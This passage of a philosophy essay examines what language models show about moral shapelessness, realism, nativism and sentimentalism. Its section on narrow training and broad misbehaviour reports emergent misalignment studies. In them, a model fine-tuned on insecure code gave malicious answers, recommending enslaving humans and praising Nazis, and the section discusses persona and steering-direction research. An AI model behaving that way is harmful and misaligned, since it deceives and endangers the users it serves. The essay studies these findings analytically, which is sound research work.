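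Guarini concludes that killing pushes the network's verdict one way and escape from a burden pushes it the other. His plot of all 326 cases by their hidden-unit values fits this account. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocent people moved a case towards one end of the main axis, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the other. He describes the network as having implicit contributory standards, which fix the direction in which a feature counts but let its weight vary. Planning, for instance, may make a killing worse in a bank robbery but less bad in a defensive war, where it keeps the violence under control.

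If Guarini is right, a network can learn from cases without being given a moral rule, but what it learns looks much like a set of rules. Dancy's appeal to networks would then count against his own view. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini connects such rules with the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity.

The experiment counts most clearly against a position more extreme than Dancy's, on which killing to escape a burden matters only as an indivisible whole. Guarini also made the task easy by using his own moral judgment to sort the cases before training the network. He divided each case into an act, a motive and a consequence, and chose 14 motives and consequences that people already think relevant. If his verdicts follow fairly regular weights, it isn't surprising that the network learned those weights.

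### A promise made under threat

Jackson, Pettit and Smith give their own example of how verdicts depend on descriptive facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, then learn that many more people died as a result and change back. The promise could keep the same weight throughout, even when other considerations outweigh it. A promise made under threat is harder to explain this way, because the threat seems to remove the promise's weight altogether.

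Suppose someone asks Tom for £50. Let P be 1 if he has promised to pay and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if he is under threat and 0 if not. On an invented scale, his moral reasons to pay might look like this:

| Case | P | T | Strength of moral reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A free promise | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| A threat, no promise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A promise made under threat | 1 | 1 | 0 |

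No system of fixed weights can reproduce the last column. The promise would have to add 5 points when there is no threat and nothing when there is one. A network with a single hidden unit can manage it. Let the unit compute

h = max(0, P − T),

and let the strength of the reason be 5h. Only the free promise makes h equal to 1, and in the other three cases it is 0.

Now suppose a mugger is threatening Tom, and Tom promises a passer-by £50 for help. Tom makes the promise because of the threat, but the promise still seems binding. Let O be 1 when the threat comes from someone other than the person asking for the money. The unit can then compute max(0, P − T + O), which equals 1 in the passer-by's case and doesn't change the earlier results.

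So far a person could state the rule in a sentence: a promise binds unless the person receiving it extorted it. But a promise can also lose its force because the person receiving it lied, because Tom was nine years old, or because circumstances changed drastically, and each exception has exceptions of its own. For example, a threat to sue over an unpaid debt doesn't cancel a promise to pay it. A large network can adjust thousands of such units together whenever it gets a case wrong. It ends up with a definite function from descriptions to verdicts, which may have no summary that a person could remember. If so, the function would be a pattern without a usable principle, and modest shapelessness would be true of it.

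### What language models add

Tsu, following Jay Garfield, objects that people could only learn a pattern that was short and clear, in which case someone should have stated it by now. If the pattern is too long for anyone to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith must explain how anyone learns it. Language models provide much of the answer. They have learned to write grammatical English and to tell a joke from an insult by adjusting billions of numbers that no one can turn into a short set of rules. People may learn differently, and certainly learn from far less text, but it's no longer mysterious that a finite system could learn a pattern that nobody can state.

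Language models also do without Guarini's ready-made features, and their judgments respond to context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one thing about each situation, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, so they were evidently not applying a flat prohibition.

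It is less clear that the models have learned the same pattern as people. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, changing strangers to family members had the largest effect, at 12 points, whereas most models responded more to the benefits. A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas but change its verdict in response to different details. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) also found that models giving direct verdicts on context-dependent cases matched people only about half as often as a method that first represented the cases by their features and then made predictions from those features.

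This matters for the second step of the argument, that learners apply moral words correctly to new cases. The evidence supports this step well for clear cases but much less well for cases that depend mostly on context, which are the ones particularists care about. Queloz (2025) raises the same difficulty in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*. A model can fill gaps in its training data if the truths in a domain are systematically connected, but normative truths may not be connected closely enough.

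Tsu also describes ways of learning a concept that require no shared feature. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples. John Horty explains competence with a concept as grasping defaults, such as that birds fly, and what defeats them. A child might similarly learn that lying is wrong by default, and then learn exceptions, such as lying to keep a party a surprise.

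These accounts undermine the claim that all wrong acts have something in common. But a learner still uses a non-moral pattern, in the sense that matters for learning, when comparing acts with typical wrongs in non-moral respects or following defaults and exceptions that mention only non-moral facts. Tsu thinks allowing exceptions concedes the point to particularists. Both sides could then accept the same description of what a network does and disagree only about whether to call it a shape.

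Tsu raises the harder question of what makes two cases similar. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, yet people call both jade. A jeweller may group them together where a chemist would not. A learner's success on new cases shows that the verdicts are regular relative to the similarities the learner relies on. A language model gets most of those similarities from human writing, so it may group two acts together only because people do.

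### Moral words in the training text

McDowell's claim was about an outsider who has only non-moral descriptions to go on, whereas a language model's pretraining text contains "cruel", "betrayed" and "unfair" millions of times. A model could therefore learn that cruel acts are usually wrong, and that certain kinds of sentence often contain "cruel", without finding a pattern in non-moral facts alone. Some particularists accept principles that link one moral notion to another, such as that being just counts in an act's favour, so they can accept that a model has learned many of these links.

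Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that fits this worry in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They argue that models improve at moral tasks much as they improve at tasks about word meaning, by learning which words occur together. They think this limits how far the models can generalise, because so much of what makes a remark morally significant goes unsaid.

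Taking moral words out of the test questions helps only a little. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) showed 14 models pairs of short phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, with and without the word "morally" after them. The internal components that favoured the better phrase functioned in much the same way without that word, so the models don't need a cue to start evaluating. But "mocking" already implies disapproval. Although Kilov and colleagues wrote vignettes without loaded words, the models they tested had learned from text full of them.

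Guarini's networks have the opposite weakness. They had no moral vocabulary to learn from, but their designer chose the relevant features for them. A decisive case against strong shapelessness would require a system that finds those features itself without relying on moral words, and nobody has yet shown that a system can do this.

### Patterns in human reactions

Expressivists can accept that there is a pattern and say that it comes from us. Consider a model that learns to predict which jokes make people laugh. It might do well on new jokes even if funny jokes share nothing except their effect on an audience, because human brains produce that effect in a regular way. A model that has read about people's anger, guilt and forgiveness could likewise learn to predict disapproval. Tsu draws a similar reply from McDowell, that people who share a way of life respond alike to acts that may have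 no pattern apart from that response.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that wrong acts still share a natural property, namely the tendency to provoke disapproval in people like us. That seems right, and it is enough to make strong shapelessness false. But it is not what a robust realist wants, because if wrongness were that tendency, whether Tom acted wrongly would depend on how people are disposed to feel about what he did.

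Learning a pattern also doesn't show that the pattern is correct. *MoralReason* (2025) reports training models to reason within particular ethical theories and then testing them on unfamiliar dilemmas. Their scores for agreement with the assigned theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the best overall results, and by 0.450 for deontology, the view that some duties bind whatever the results. Models can therefore extend conflicting theories to new cases, as well as argue from them. People can also learn to apply the terms of a discourse that is entirely false.

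### Which views gain

Strong shapelessness loses some credibility. Its defenders have to say that models and people can judge new cases only with the help of moral words or shared reactions, and that claim becomes less attractive the easier the task looks for a system with no human upbringing. Modest shapelessness becomes more credible, because language models classify acts without anyone being able to state how, although Guarini's results suggest that many individual considerations may still affect verdicts in a consistent direction.

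The evidence supports naturalist realism a little. Naturalist realists need wrong acts to share a natural property, and the evidence makes it more likely that a suitable candidate exists. They still have to show that wrongness is that property, and that it doesn't depend on what people think or feel.

Moral functionalism, which Jackson developed with Pettit, is the view that fits most closely. According to moral functionalists, ordinary moral beliefs form a network. Some link moral words with descriptions (breaking a promise is usually wrong), some link moral words with one another (wrong acts deserve blame) and some link them with motives (people who think an act wrong tend to avoid it). They take "wrong" to refer to whichever natural property best fits the role these beliefs give the word, much as "the murderer" in a detective's theory refers to whoever best fits the clues. A language model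 learns a great many of these links together, which makes it plausible that they contain enough information to guide someone's judgments about new cases.

However, Jackson means the beliefs people would hold after prolonged criticism and reflection, whereas a model learns the beliefs they hold now. He expected people to converge, but allowed that if they didn't, "right" might pick out different properties for different communities. Moral functionalism would then look more like relativism than robust realism.

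Non-naturalists have no reason to change their minds, because wrongness could be a further fact that accompanies a natural pattern. Moore, a non-naturalist, defended a general principle about which acts are right. Relativists can expect a learnable pattern for each moral code. Expressivists may even be slightly better off. McDowell used shapelessness to argue against views like theirs. If a moral term only added an attitude to a description, he argued, an outsider should be able to learn the description and predict where the term applies. If outsiders can do that, expressivists no longer have to answer this objection.

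Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* gives a reason to keep all these changes small. He argues that if moral terms are shapeless, so are a wide variety of non-evaluative terms, for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. In that case, a model's success with "wrong" may be no better evidence about metaethics than its success with "game".

### An experiment without moral words

Linguists have developed a method that could sharpen the test. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered-corpus training, in which researchers delete a grammatical construction from the training text, train a model on the rest, and test whether it can still handle the construction. The models in that study generalised well from indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports filtering on a much larger scale, up to 5.6 billion tokens, but it also mentions earlier work in which models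 learned from direct evidence and failed to generalise from indirect cues.

In a moral version, researchers would delete sentences containing words such as "wrong", "ought", "cruel" and "betrayed" from the training corpus. They would then show the trained model a few hundred plain descriptions of acts, labelled A or B according to whether people had judged them wrong or permissible. They would test the model on kinds of cases missing from those examples. The examples might include ordinary broken promises, and the test might include promises made under threat, some to a mugger and others to a passer-by. To measure how much of any failure came from having less training text, they would compare the model with a second one, trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random.

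If strong shapelessness is true, the filtered model should do little better than chance on the new kinds of case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith should expect it to do nearly as well as the second model. To test the appeal to human reactions, a third corpus could also leave out sentences in which people cry, apologise or stop speaking to one another. If performance then dropped sharply, that would suggest that the filtered model had been relying on how people respond to acts rather than on the acts themselves.

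The filtering would be hard to do well. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) warns that the remaining sentences may still contain important cues, even for grammar, where it is much easier to say what to remove. "She never lent him money again" contains no moral word, but a reader can infer a good deal from it about what he did. Human judges would also still supply the A and B labels, so even a completely successful experiment could not show whether the model had found what makes acts wrong or what makes people call them wrong.

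## Whether models contain a unified concept of the good

A learnable pattern can still cover an arbitrary mix of things, like the items an airline bans from the cabin. Some naturalist realists think moral goodness is more unified than that. They compare it to health, which takes many forms but isn't an arbitrary collection. If they are right, a model that has learned to use moral words might also represent goodness as one thing, and researchers can look inside models to check.

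### Goodness and health

People in good health tend to sleep well, fight off infections, heal quickly and have energy for the day. None of these is necessary for health, and no definition can specify exactly which combinations are enough. They go together because each makes the others more likely and the body has mechanisms that maintain all of them. Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), calls such a group of properties a homeostatic cluster. Researchers find out what belongs to a cluster by studying the world, as biologists find out what unites a species. A cluster's boundaries stay vague even when all the facts are known. Some people, for example, are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill.

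Boyd thinks that moral goodness is a cluster of this kind. Its members satisfy important human needs, which probably include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and rules of courtesy help keep them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens whatever unites them. Tom acted badly by this standard, since he risked his friend's health and damaged both a friendship and the trust that cooperation needs. The view is realist in the robust sense, because people can be wrong about what they need. Bloomfield draws the same comparison in *Of Goodness and Healthiness* to argue that moral properties are no more suspect than others we take for granted.

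Boyd also has to explain why the word "good" refers to this cluster. He holds that a word refers to a property when the property regulates how people use the word, so that what they say with it tends over time to become approximately true of the property. People referred to H2O as "water" long before anyone knew chemistry, because they were dealing with H2O all along. The regulation can be quite imperfect. Seventeenth-century theories of matter were far from the truth, but close enough for later scientists to improve on.

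Boyd wrote long before language models existed, but someone could use them to argue for his view:

1. Models trained on human writing represent moral goodness as one thing.
2. The best explanation is that people use their moral words in a connected way.
3. The best explanation of that connection is that a real cluster of properties regulates those words.
4. So "good" names a real cluster.

Researchers can test the first premise directly. The third is harder to test, because people might use moral words in a connected way for reasons unrelated to a cluster of human goods.

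### How a probe finds a direction

A model's activations at any one layer are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point x in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It classifies a sentence as morally loaded if w · x + b > 0, where w is the list of weights and b sets the threshold. The weights also define a direction in that space, and moving x in that direction raises the probe's score for how likely the sentence is to be morally loaded.

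Two probes give two arrows, u and v, and their cosine similarity measures how nearly the arrows point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Random arrows in a space with 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a modest positive average similarity needs an explanation.

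In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson compared the arrows for six moral foundations. For each foundation, he trained a probe on 32 pairs of sentences, each made up of a morally loaded sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The six arrows would nearly coincide if models represented only that something moral was going on, and would be perpendicular if models represented care, fairness and the rest as unrelated subjects.

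The result was in between. In a small OLMo model, the average cosine ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 across layers, and every pair of foundations had a positive cosine. A larger OLMo model gave slightly lower averages. A cosine of 0.26 is an angle of about 75 degrees, so the arrows are much closer to perpendicular than to parallel. If all six stood at exactly 0.26 to one another, one could write each of them as

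vᵢ = √0.26 m + √0.74 rᵢ,

where m is a direction they all share and rᵢ is peculiar to one foundation. About a quarter of each arrow's squared length would then be common to all six.

To check that his method doesn't itself create a shared direction, Reblitz-Richardson repeated it with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between their directions was only 0.013. This rules out one artefact, but the concepts are largely unrelated, so nobody would expect them to share a direction. A harder comparison would use related kinds of non-moral evaluation, such as tasty, beautiful, useful and healthy. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he did not test whether the shared direction reflects emotional charge rather than morality. He also used only models from the OLMo family.

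The foundations did not form the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts (care, fairness and liberty; loyalty, authority and sanctity). Care most often paired with sanctity. The test was too weak to rule out the predicted grouping, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. In *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Karami, Zandi and Hatami did find a structure consistent with the theory in several mid-sized models. The layers where they found it also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be, and the structure of those layers resembled patterns of activity in a region of the human brain.

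Boyd's view depends little on which grouping is right, because the foundations are kinds of moral concern and his cluster consists of things people need. A closer test would be to train probes for friendship, health, control over one's life and the other goods on his list, and check whether the resulting directions group together.

### Separate foundations and a single good

Yu and colleagues take the separateness of the foundations as support for pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions, over theories that reduce it to harm. Their evidence is partly causal, unlike evidence from probes. They added each foundation's direction to a model's activations while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted towards that foundation roughly in proportion to the amount added, so models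 evidently use these directions and don't merely carry the information. The directions also roughly matched people's labels for Reddit posts.

But the method is better at finding differences than at finding unity. To compute each direction, Yu and colleagues took the average activation for one foundation and subtracted the average for the other foundations or for merely unconventional behaviour, which removes much of what the foundations have in common. Separate directions are also compatible with an underlying unity. A doctor can tell measles from a broken leg, though both are failures of health. Likewise, both a harm theorist and Boyd can expect a model to distinguish betrayal from cruelty.

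### Moral value and other kinds of value

A model could have a unified concept of the good that is too broad to be moral. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral value from good grammar and high price. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an act and the number of grammatical errors varied independently, and another 68 in which an irrelevant object, such as a watch, varied in price. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but several models separated the two much less well.

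| Model | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It could price objects fairly well when it saw them alone, with a correlation of 0.78 with real prices, but when they appeared in full sentences, its price ratings followed the morality of the act far more closely than the price of the object. When Cho and colleagues interfered with the moral direction in Qwen's activations, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which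 shows that moral information had been distorting the price ratings.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the word "good" is partly to blame, because people use it for deeds, sentences and bargains alike. Peter Geach argued in 1956 that the meaning of "good", like that of "large", depends on the noun it describes. A good tennis player may be a bad father, just as a large mouse is not a large animal. Judith Jarvis Thomson built on this idea to deny that there is any single property of goodness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains. If she is right, a model with one direction for everything people call good has learned how people use the word rather than a property those things share.

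Boyd needs only moral goodness to be unified, so he could accept this about sentences and watches. But he should be wary of using Qwen as evidence, because we would not expect a representation of friendship, health and cooperation to lower the price of a watch, while a representation of general approval might. However, grammar and price had almost no effect on the models' moral ratings, and a single scale of approval would predict influence in both directions. The newer closed models in the study also kept the three kinds of value separate in their ratings. OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, still mixed moral and grammatical value, so the newer systems may have learned to correct for an overlap that remains inside them.

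### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The most striking apparent evidence for a single good-to-bad dimension comes from an experiment that changed a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans 2025), Evans's team trained GPT-4o on examples in which a novice asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a hidden security flaw. The trained model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect the team calls emergent misalignment. It recommended enslaving humans, expressed admiration for Nazis and gave dangerous advice.

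Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason. So flawed code alone doesn't cause the change, which seems to depend on the assistant wronging someone. Base models showed the effect too, so it doesn't depend on earlier training as an assistant.

A unified concept of the good would explain why training a model to write harmful code can also lead it to praise Nazis. If both behaviors lie in the same direction inside the model, training that pushes it toward one will also push it toward the other. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites support for this from Soligo and colleagues (2025), who extracted a "misalignment direction" from models trained on different harmful datasets and found that the directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

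Li and colleagues think the similarity came from the datasets, which all consisted of people asking for advice. When they extracted directions from models trained on a wider range of material, the similarity often disappeared.

| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
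| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |

If one moral dimension explained all of this, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code should be close together. Removing the insecure-code direction should also have reduced misaligned answers in a model trained on bad medical advice, but the rate rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Removing that model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent.

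The last row of the table is even harder to interpret in moral terms. The unpopular tastes included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody. A direction shared by bad medical advice and bad taste in music may have more to do with giving answers that people dislike, or with chatting, than with wrongdoing.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how close a question is to the training data. They took 822 prompts from real users and used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the harmful training examples. They then trained the model on those examples and scored how malicious its answers to the prompts were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant prompt always got a less malicious answer. They report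 the best layer for each model, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the relationship appeared in many layers.

The result shows that the misbehaviour fades with distance, but it doesn't explain why bad code should affect answers about politics at all. The connection could be a local resemblance between certain questions and certain training examples, rather than a scale of goodness that applies to everything the model knows.

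### Personas

Evans suggests that the assistant's character explains the connection. A malicious assistant is much more likely than an honest one to sabotage a beginner's code, so each training step on such code makes the assistant a little more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects one persona from the many in a base model.

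Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because models they simply told to be evil behaved differently. Those models' maliciousness had almost no consistent relation to distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.08. I don't think this settles the matter, because an instruction to be evil is present whatever the user asks, whereas a persona learned from coding examples might appear mostly when a conversation resembles coding. Evans's team had already found that questions formatted like the training data produced more misaligned answers.

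Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide causal evidence that a persona is sometimes involved in misalignment. They took a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent when they added a random direction. Removing the direction from a model that often misbehaved cut its rate of misbehaviour from 21 to 10 per cent.

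But the direction did not always play this role. Training on insecure code produced 3.4 per cent misaligned answers when Drake and Eberstadt trained only a small set of added weights, and 0.3 per cent when they trained the whole model on the same data. Steering a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19 to 28 per cent. If the direction only measured how bad a model was, steering away from it should have lowered the rate. Even within one model, more than one mechanism seems to produce bad behaviour.

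Models can also behave well in more than one way. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a small Mistral model trained to help with anything, including harmful requests. They trained it on 500 examples of good responses in a single area, either harassment or illegal acts, together with ordinary helpful answers. The model became safer in general, even in areas they had filtered out of the examples. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and on its own it would support a single dimension running from bad behavior to good.

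However, Del Pinal and colleagues had produced the good responses from four different statements of principle: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-based and one that told the model to defer to humans. Each version of the model adopted the outlook reflected in its training examples. The one trained on consequentialist responses, for example, agreed more with consequentialist claims than with deontological ones. So the models all generally refused harmful requests but differed over what makes an act right. People often show a similar pattern, agreeing that mugging is wrong while disagreeing about euthanasia.

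### From a concept to a property

The first premise of the argument is therefore only partly true. Models' moral representations overlap, and the effects of training in one area can spread to others, but nobody has found a single direction that accounts for all of this.

Gardeners have a unified concept of a weed, although weeds have no botanical nature in common. Weeds are plants that people don't want where they are growing. Gardeners recognise them quickly, agree about most of them and write about them at length, so a model could easily learn a strong "weed" direction. Wrong acts could likewise be united only by people's reactions, as the comparison with jokes suggested. If people tend to condemn cruelty, treachery and fraud in the same tone and often in the same sentence, a model will represent them as related whether or not they share anything else.

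Stories would strengthen the effect. The villain of a novel often lies, steals and is unkind to servants, and a model trained on enough novels will predict that someone who does one of these things will do the others. That could explain emergent misalignment without any cluster of moral properties. Boyd could reply that novelists write villains this way because vices really do go together, since a person who doesn't care about others has little reason to be honest with them. He may be right, but he would need evidence about people, because the text would look much the same whether vices go together in life or only in fiction.

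A similar worry appears in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It treats emergent misalignment as mildly good news but doubts that the "goodness" direction inside a model matches actual goodness. For instance, the direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. Such a direction would still do well on ordinary cases, where consensus and human needs agree, and the experiments so far have mostly used such cases.

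A fragmented concept wouldn't refute Boyd's view either. People with muddled ideas about health can still refer to health, and Boyd says that two communities may define a moral term differently and still refer to the same property. But if his view allows for a fragmented concept nearly as easily as a unified one, finding a unified concept can't make his view much more probable. Expressivists would also expect a good deal of unity, because attitudes of approval and disapproval tend to spread from one trait to another.

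Boyd's cluster exists only if friendship, health, cooperation and control over one's own life tend to sustain one another, and institutions such as democracy help them do so. Social scientists can study this without examining the internals of a language model. If they found that these goods rise and fall together across many societies, and worked out why, they would have much better evidence for the cluster than a cosine of 0.26. Boyd would still have to show that the word "good" tracks the cluster even when people approve of something that damages it.

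## Moral judgment without an innate moral faculty, emotion or motivation

Some psychologists and philosophers think a mind cannot make moral judgments unless it has an innate moral faculty, feels emotions, or tends to act on those judgments. Before training, a language model contains nothing about morality. It may feel nothing, and it sometimes does things that it would describe as harmful if asked. If such a system makes moral judgments, some of these claims are false, and metaethical arguments that rely on those claims have a false premise.

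### An innate moral faculty

Moral nativists believe that important parts of human moral psychology are innate. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, argue that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. They base their programme on Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn.

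John Mikhail's *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism* (2020) gives two main arguments for moral nativism. The argument for moral grammar is that people can judge any number of new cases, so they must be applying rules, most of which they cannot state. The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is that children hear too little moral instruction to have learned everything they know about morality from it.

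The usual illustration is a pair of cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people think a bystander may divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. One principle that separates the cases is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect only if the agent neither aims at the bad effect nor needs it as a means to the good one. Few parents explain this doctrine to their children. Dwyer (2008), in *Mind Your Morals*, thinks the doctrine is too crude to be innate. She accepts that upbringing influences which acts a child condemns, but does not think upbringing can explain why every normally developing child comes to make moral judgments at all.

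Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, offer an alternative that needs no moral grammar. Suppose a girl hears her parents scold her brothers five times, each time for throwing a toy into the pond. They never scold anyone for leaving a toy there that somebody else threw in. She wonders whether the family rule forbids only throwing toys in, or also forbids leaving them there. Say there are four ways to break the narrow rule, and that the broad rule covers those four and four more. If the scoldings are a random sample of violations, each one had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. Together they favour the narrow rule by

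(1/4)^5 / (1/8)^5 = 2^5 = 32.

If she began undecided, she should now be 32/33, or about 97 per cent, confident that the rule is only about throwing. She has learned to distinguish doing something from allowing it, although nobody mentioned the distinction. Nichols and colleagues call the underlying idea the size principle and say it also helps explain how children learn words.

With these invented numbers, a single scolding would make her only 67 per cent confident. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people infer an act-based rule (one against doing something) from just one example. A nativist could attribute this to an innate bias. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned to expect act-based rules because most of the rules they have encountered are act-based.

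Nativists can reasonably reply that the girl needs the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause before she can compare the two rules. They can add that rules about self-defence or negligence are far more complicated than a rule about toys, and that showing how a child could learn something does not show that children learn it that way.

Language models seem to strengthen the case that moral distinctions can be learned, since they make many of them without a built-in moral grammar. For example, in experiments described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models tended to favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas. They may have learned the difference between doing and allowing from text, although developers also train them to be cautious, which could explain the same tendency.

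Linguists and philosophers have already had this argument about grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* describes a model's success as a possibility proof that a system with no innate knowledge of grammar can learn it from data. This counts against nativists who say that such learning is impossible. Showing that children learn the same way would also require showing that the model had no advantage that children lack.

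Models read far more words than children hear. The encyclopedia cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so even a child in a talkative household hears only about 70 million by age ten. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to about 84,000 times that many tokens. For morality, the content of the text matters at least as much as the quantity. Nativists say that nobody teaches children the doctrine of double effect, but a model has probably read hundreds of explanations of it, along with legal judgments, sermons and arguments about trolley problems, so its stimulus isn't poor.

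Researchers who study grammar have tried to remove these advantages. In the BabyLM challenge, they train models on only 10 or 100 million tokens. The preliminary results encourage both sides. Vong and colleagues trained a network on about a year and a half of video and sound from a camera worn by one child, and it learned to match words to pictures about as well as a much larger system. But a camera can record a ball more easily than what makes an act unfair, and a similar experiment for morality would need to include the apologies, tears and arguments that children witness.

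Even a model trained on a child's experience might not learn what a child learns. Poverty of the stimulus arguments are about what people know, not what they say, and a model could reach the same verdicts in a different way. Linguists test whether models learn as people do by using artificial languages that no human community speaks, such as one that reverses every sentence. Some argue that models learn these as readily as real languages, which would suggest that models learn differently from us. Kallini and colleagues, however, found that models learn real languages more readily.

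A moral version might use a code in which a promise binds only if the promisee's name has an even number of letters. Dwyer thinks a universal moral grammar limits which moralities a child can acquire, so she should expect children to find this code much harder to acquire than an ordinary one of the same complexity. If models learned both equally easily, their success with ordinary morality would be little evidence of how children acquire it.

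Nativism would matter for metaethics if it were true, but philosophers disagree about how. Lopez (2018) notes that some think it gives us reason to be sceptical about morality, presumably because evolution could have produced a moral faculty whether or not its judgments were true. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, argues instead that Mikhail's research partly vindicates W. D. Ross's theory of our obligations. Schwind assumes that moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature people, but a robust realist will want a reason to think those convictions are correct.

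The comparison with grammar creates a further problem for realists. In *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail reads John Rawls as treating the subject matter of moral theory as something inside the mind. Grammar is plausibly like this, since a sentence is grammatical in English if the rules in every English speaker's head allow it. If morality were the same, a moral verdict that everyone's faculty supported could not be false. Realists can accept that people have an innate moral faculty but deny that moral truth depends on it, just as people may have an innate sense of number without arithmetic depending on it.

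Learning accounts of moral judgment seem more favorable to realism. In an abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, Peter Railton compares moral learning to the way foraging animals form expectations about their surroundings, including what is good or bad for them. This suggests that our moral intuitions respond to something real. But *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers still need a reason to trust their intuitions, however sophisticated the learning behind them. The girl by the pond, for example, reasoned well from her evidence, but she learned her parents' rule, which may be silly.

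### Emotion

Sentimentalists believe that moral judgment depends on emotion. They often cite moral dumbfounding, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made famous. In his experiments, people hear about an act that is disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Many call the act wrong and continue to do so even after failing to defend any of their reasons. Their verdict seems to come from a feeling rather than from those reasons.

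*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presents cases of this kind to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do and were less inclined to prevent them, but their judgments followed a similar pattern. How wrong they rated an act depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. The study concludes that the structure of intuitive moral thinking can emerge from language alone.

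The harm result is less surprising than it sounds, because psychologists design these stories to be harmless. If nearly all the harm ratings were low, they could not have predicted much. The bother result is more interesting, because we would expect it from a person whose judgments come from disgust.

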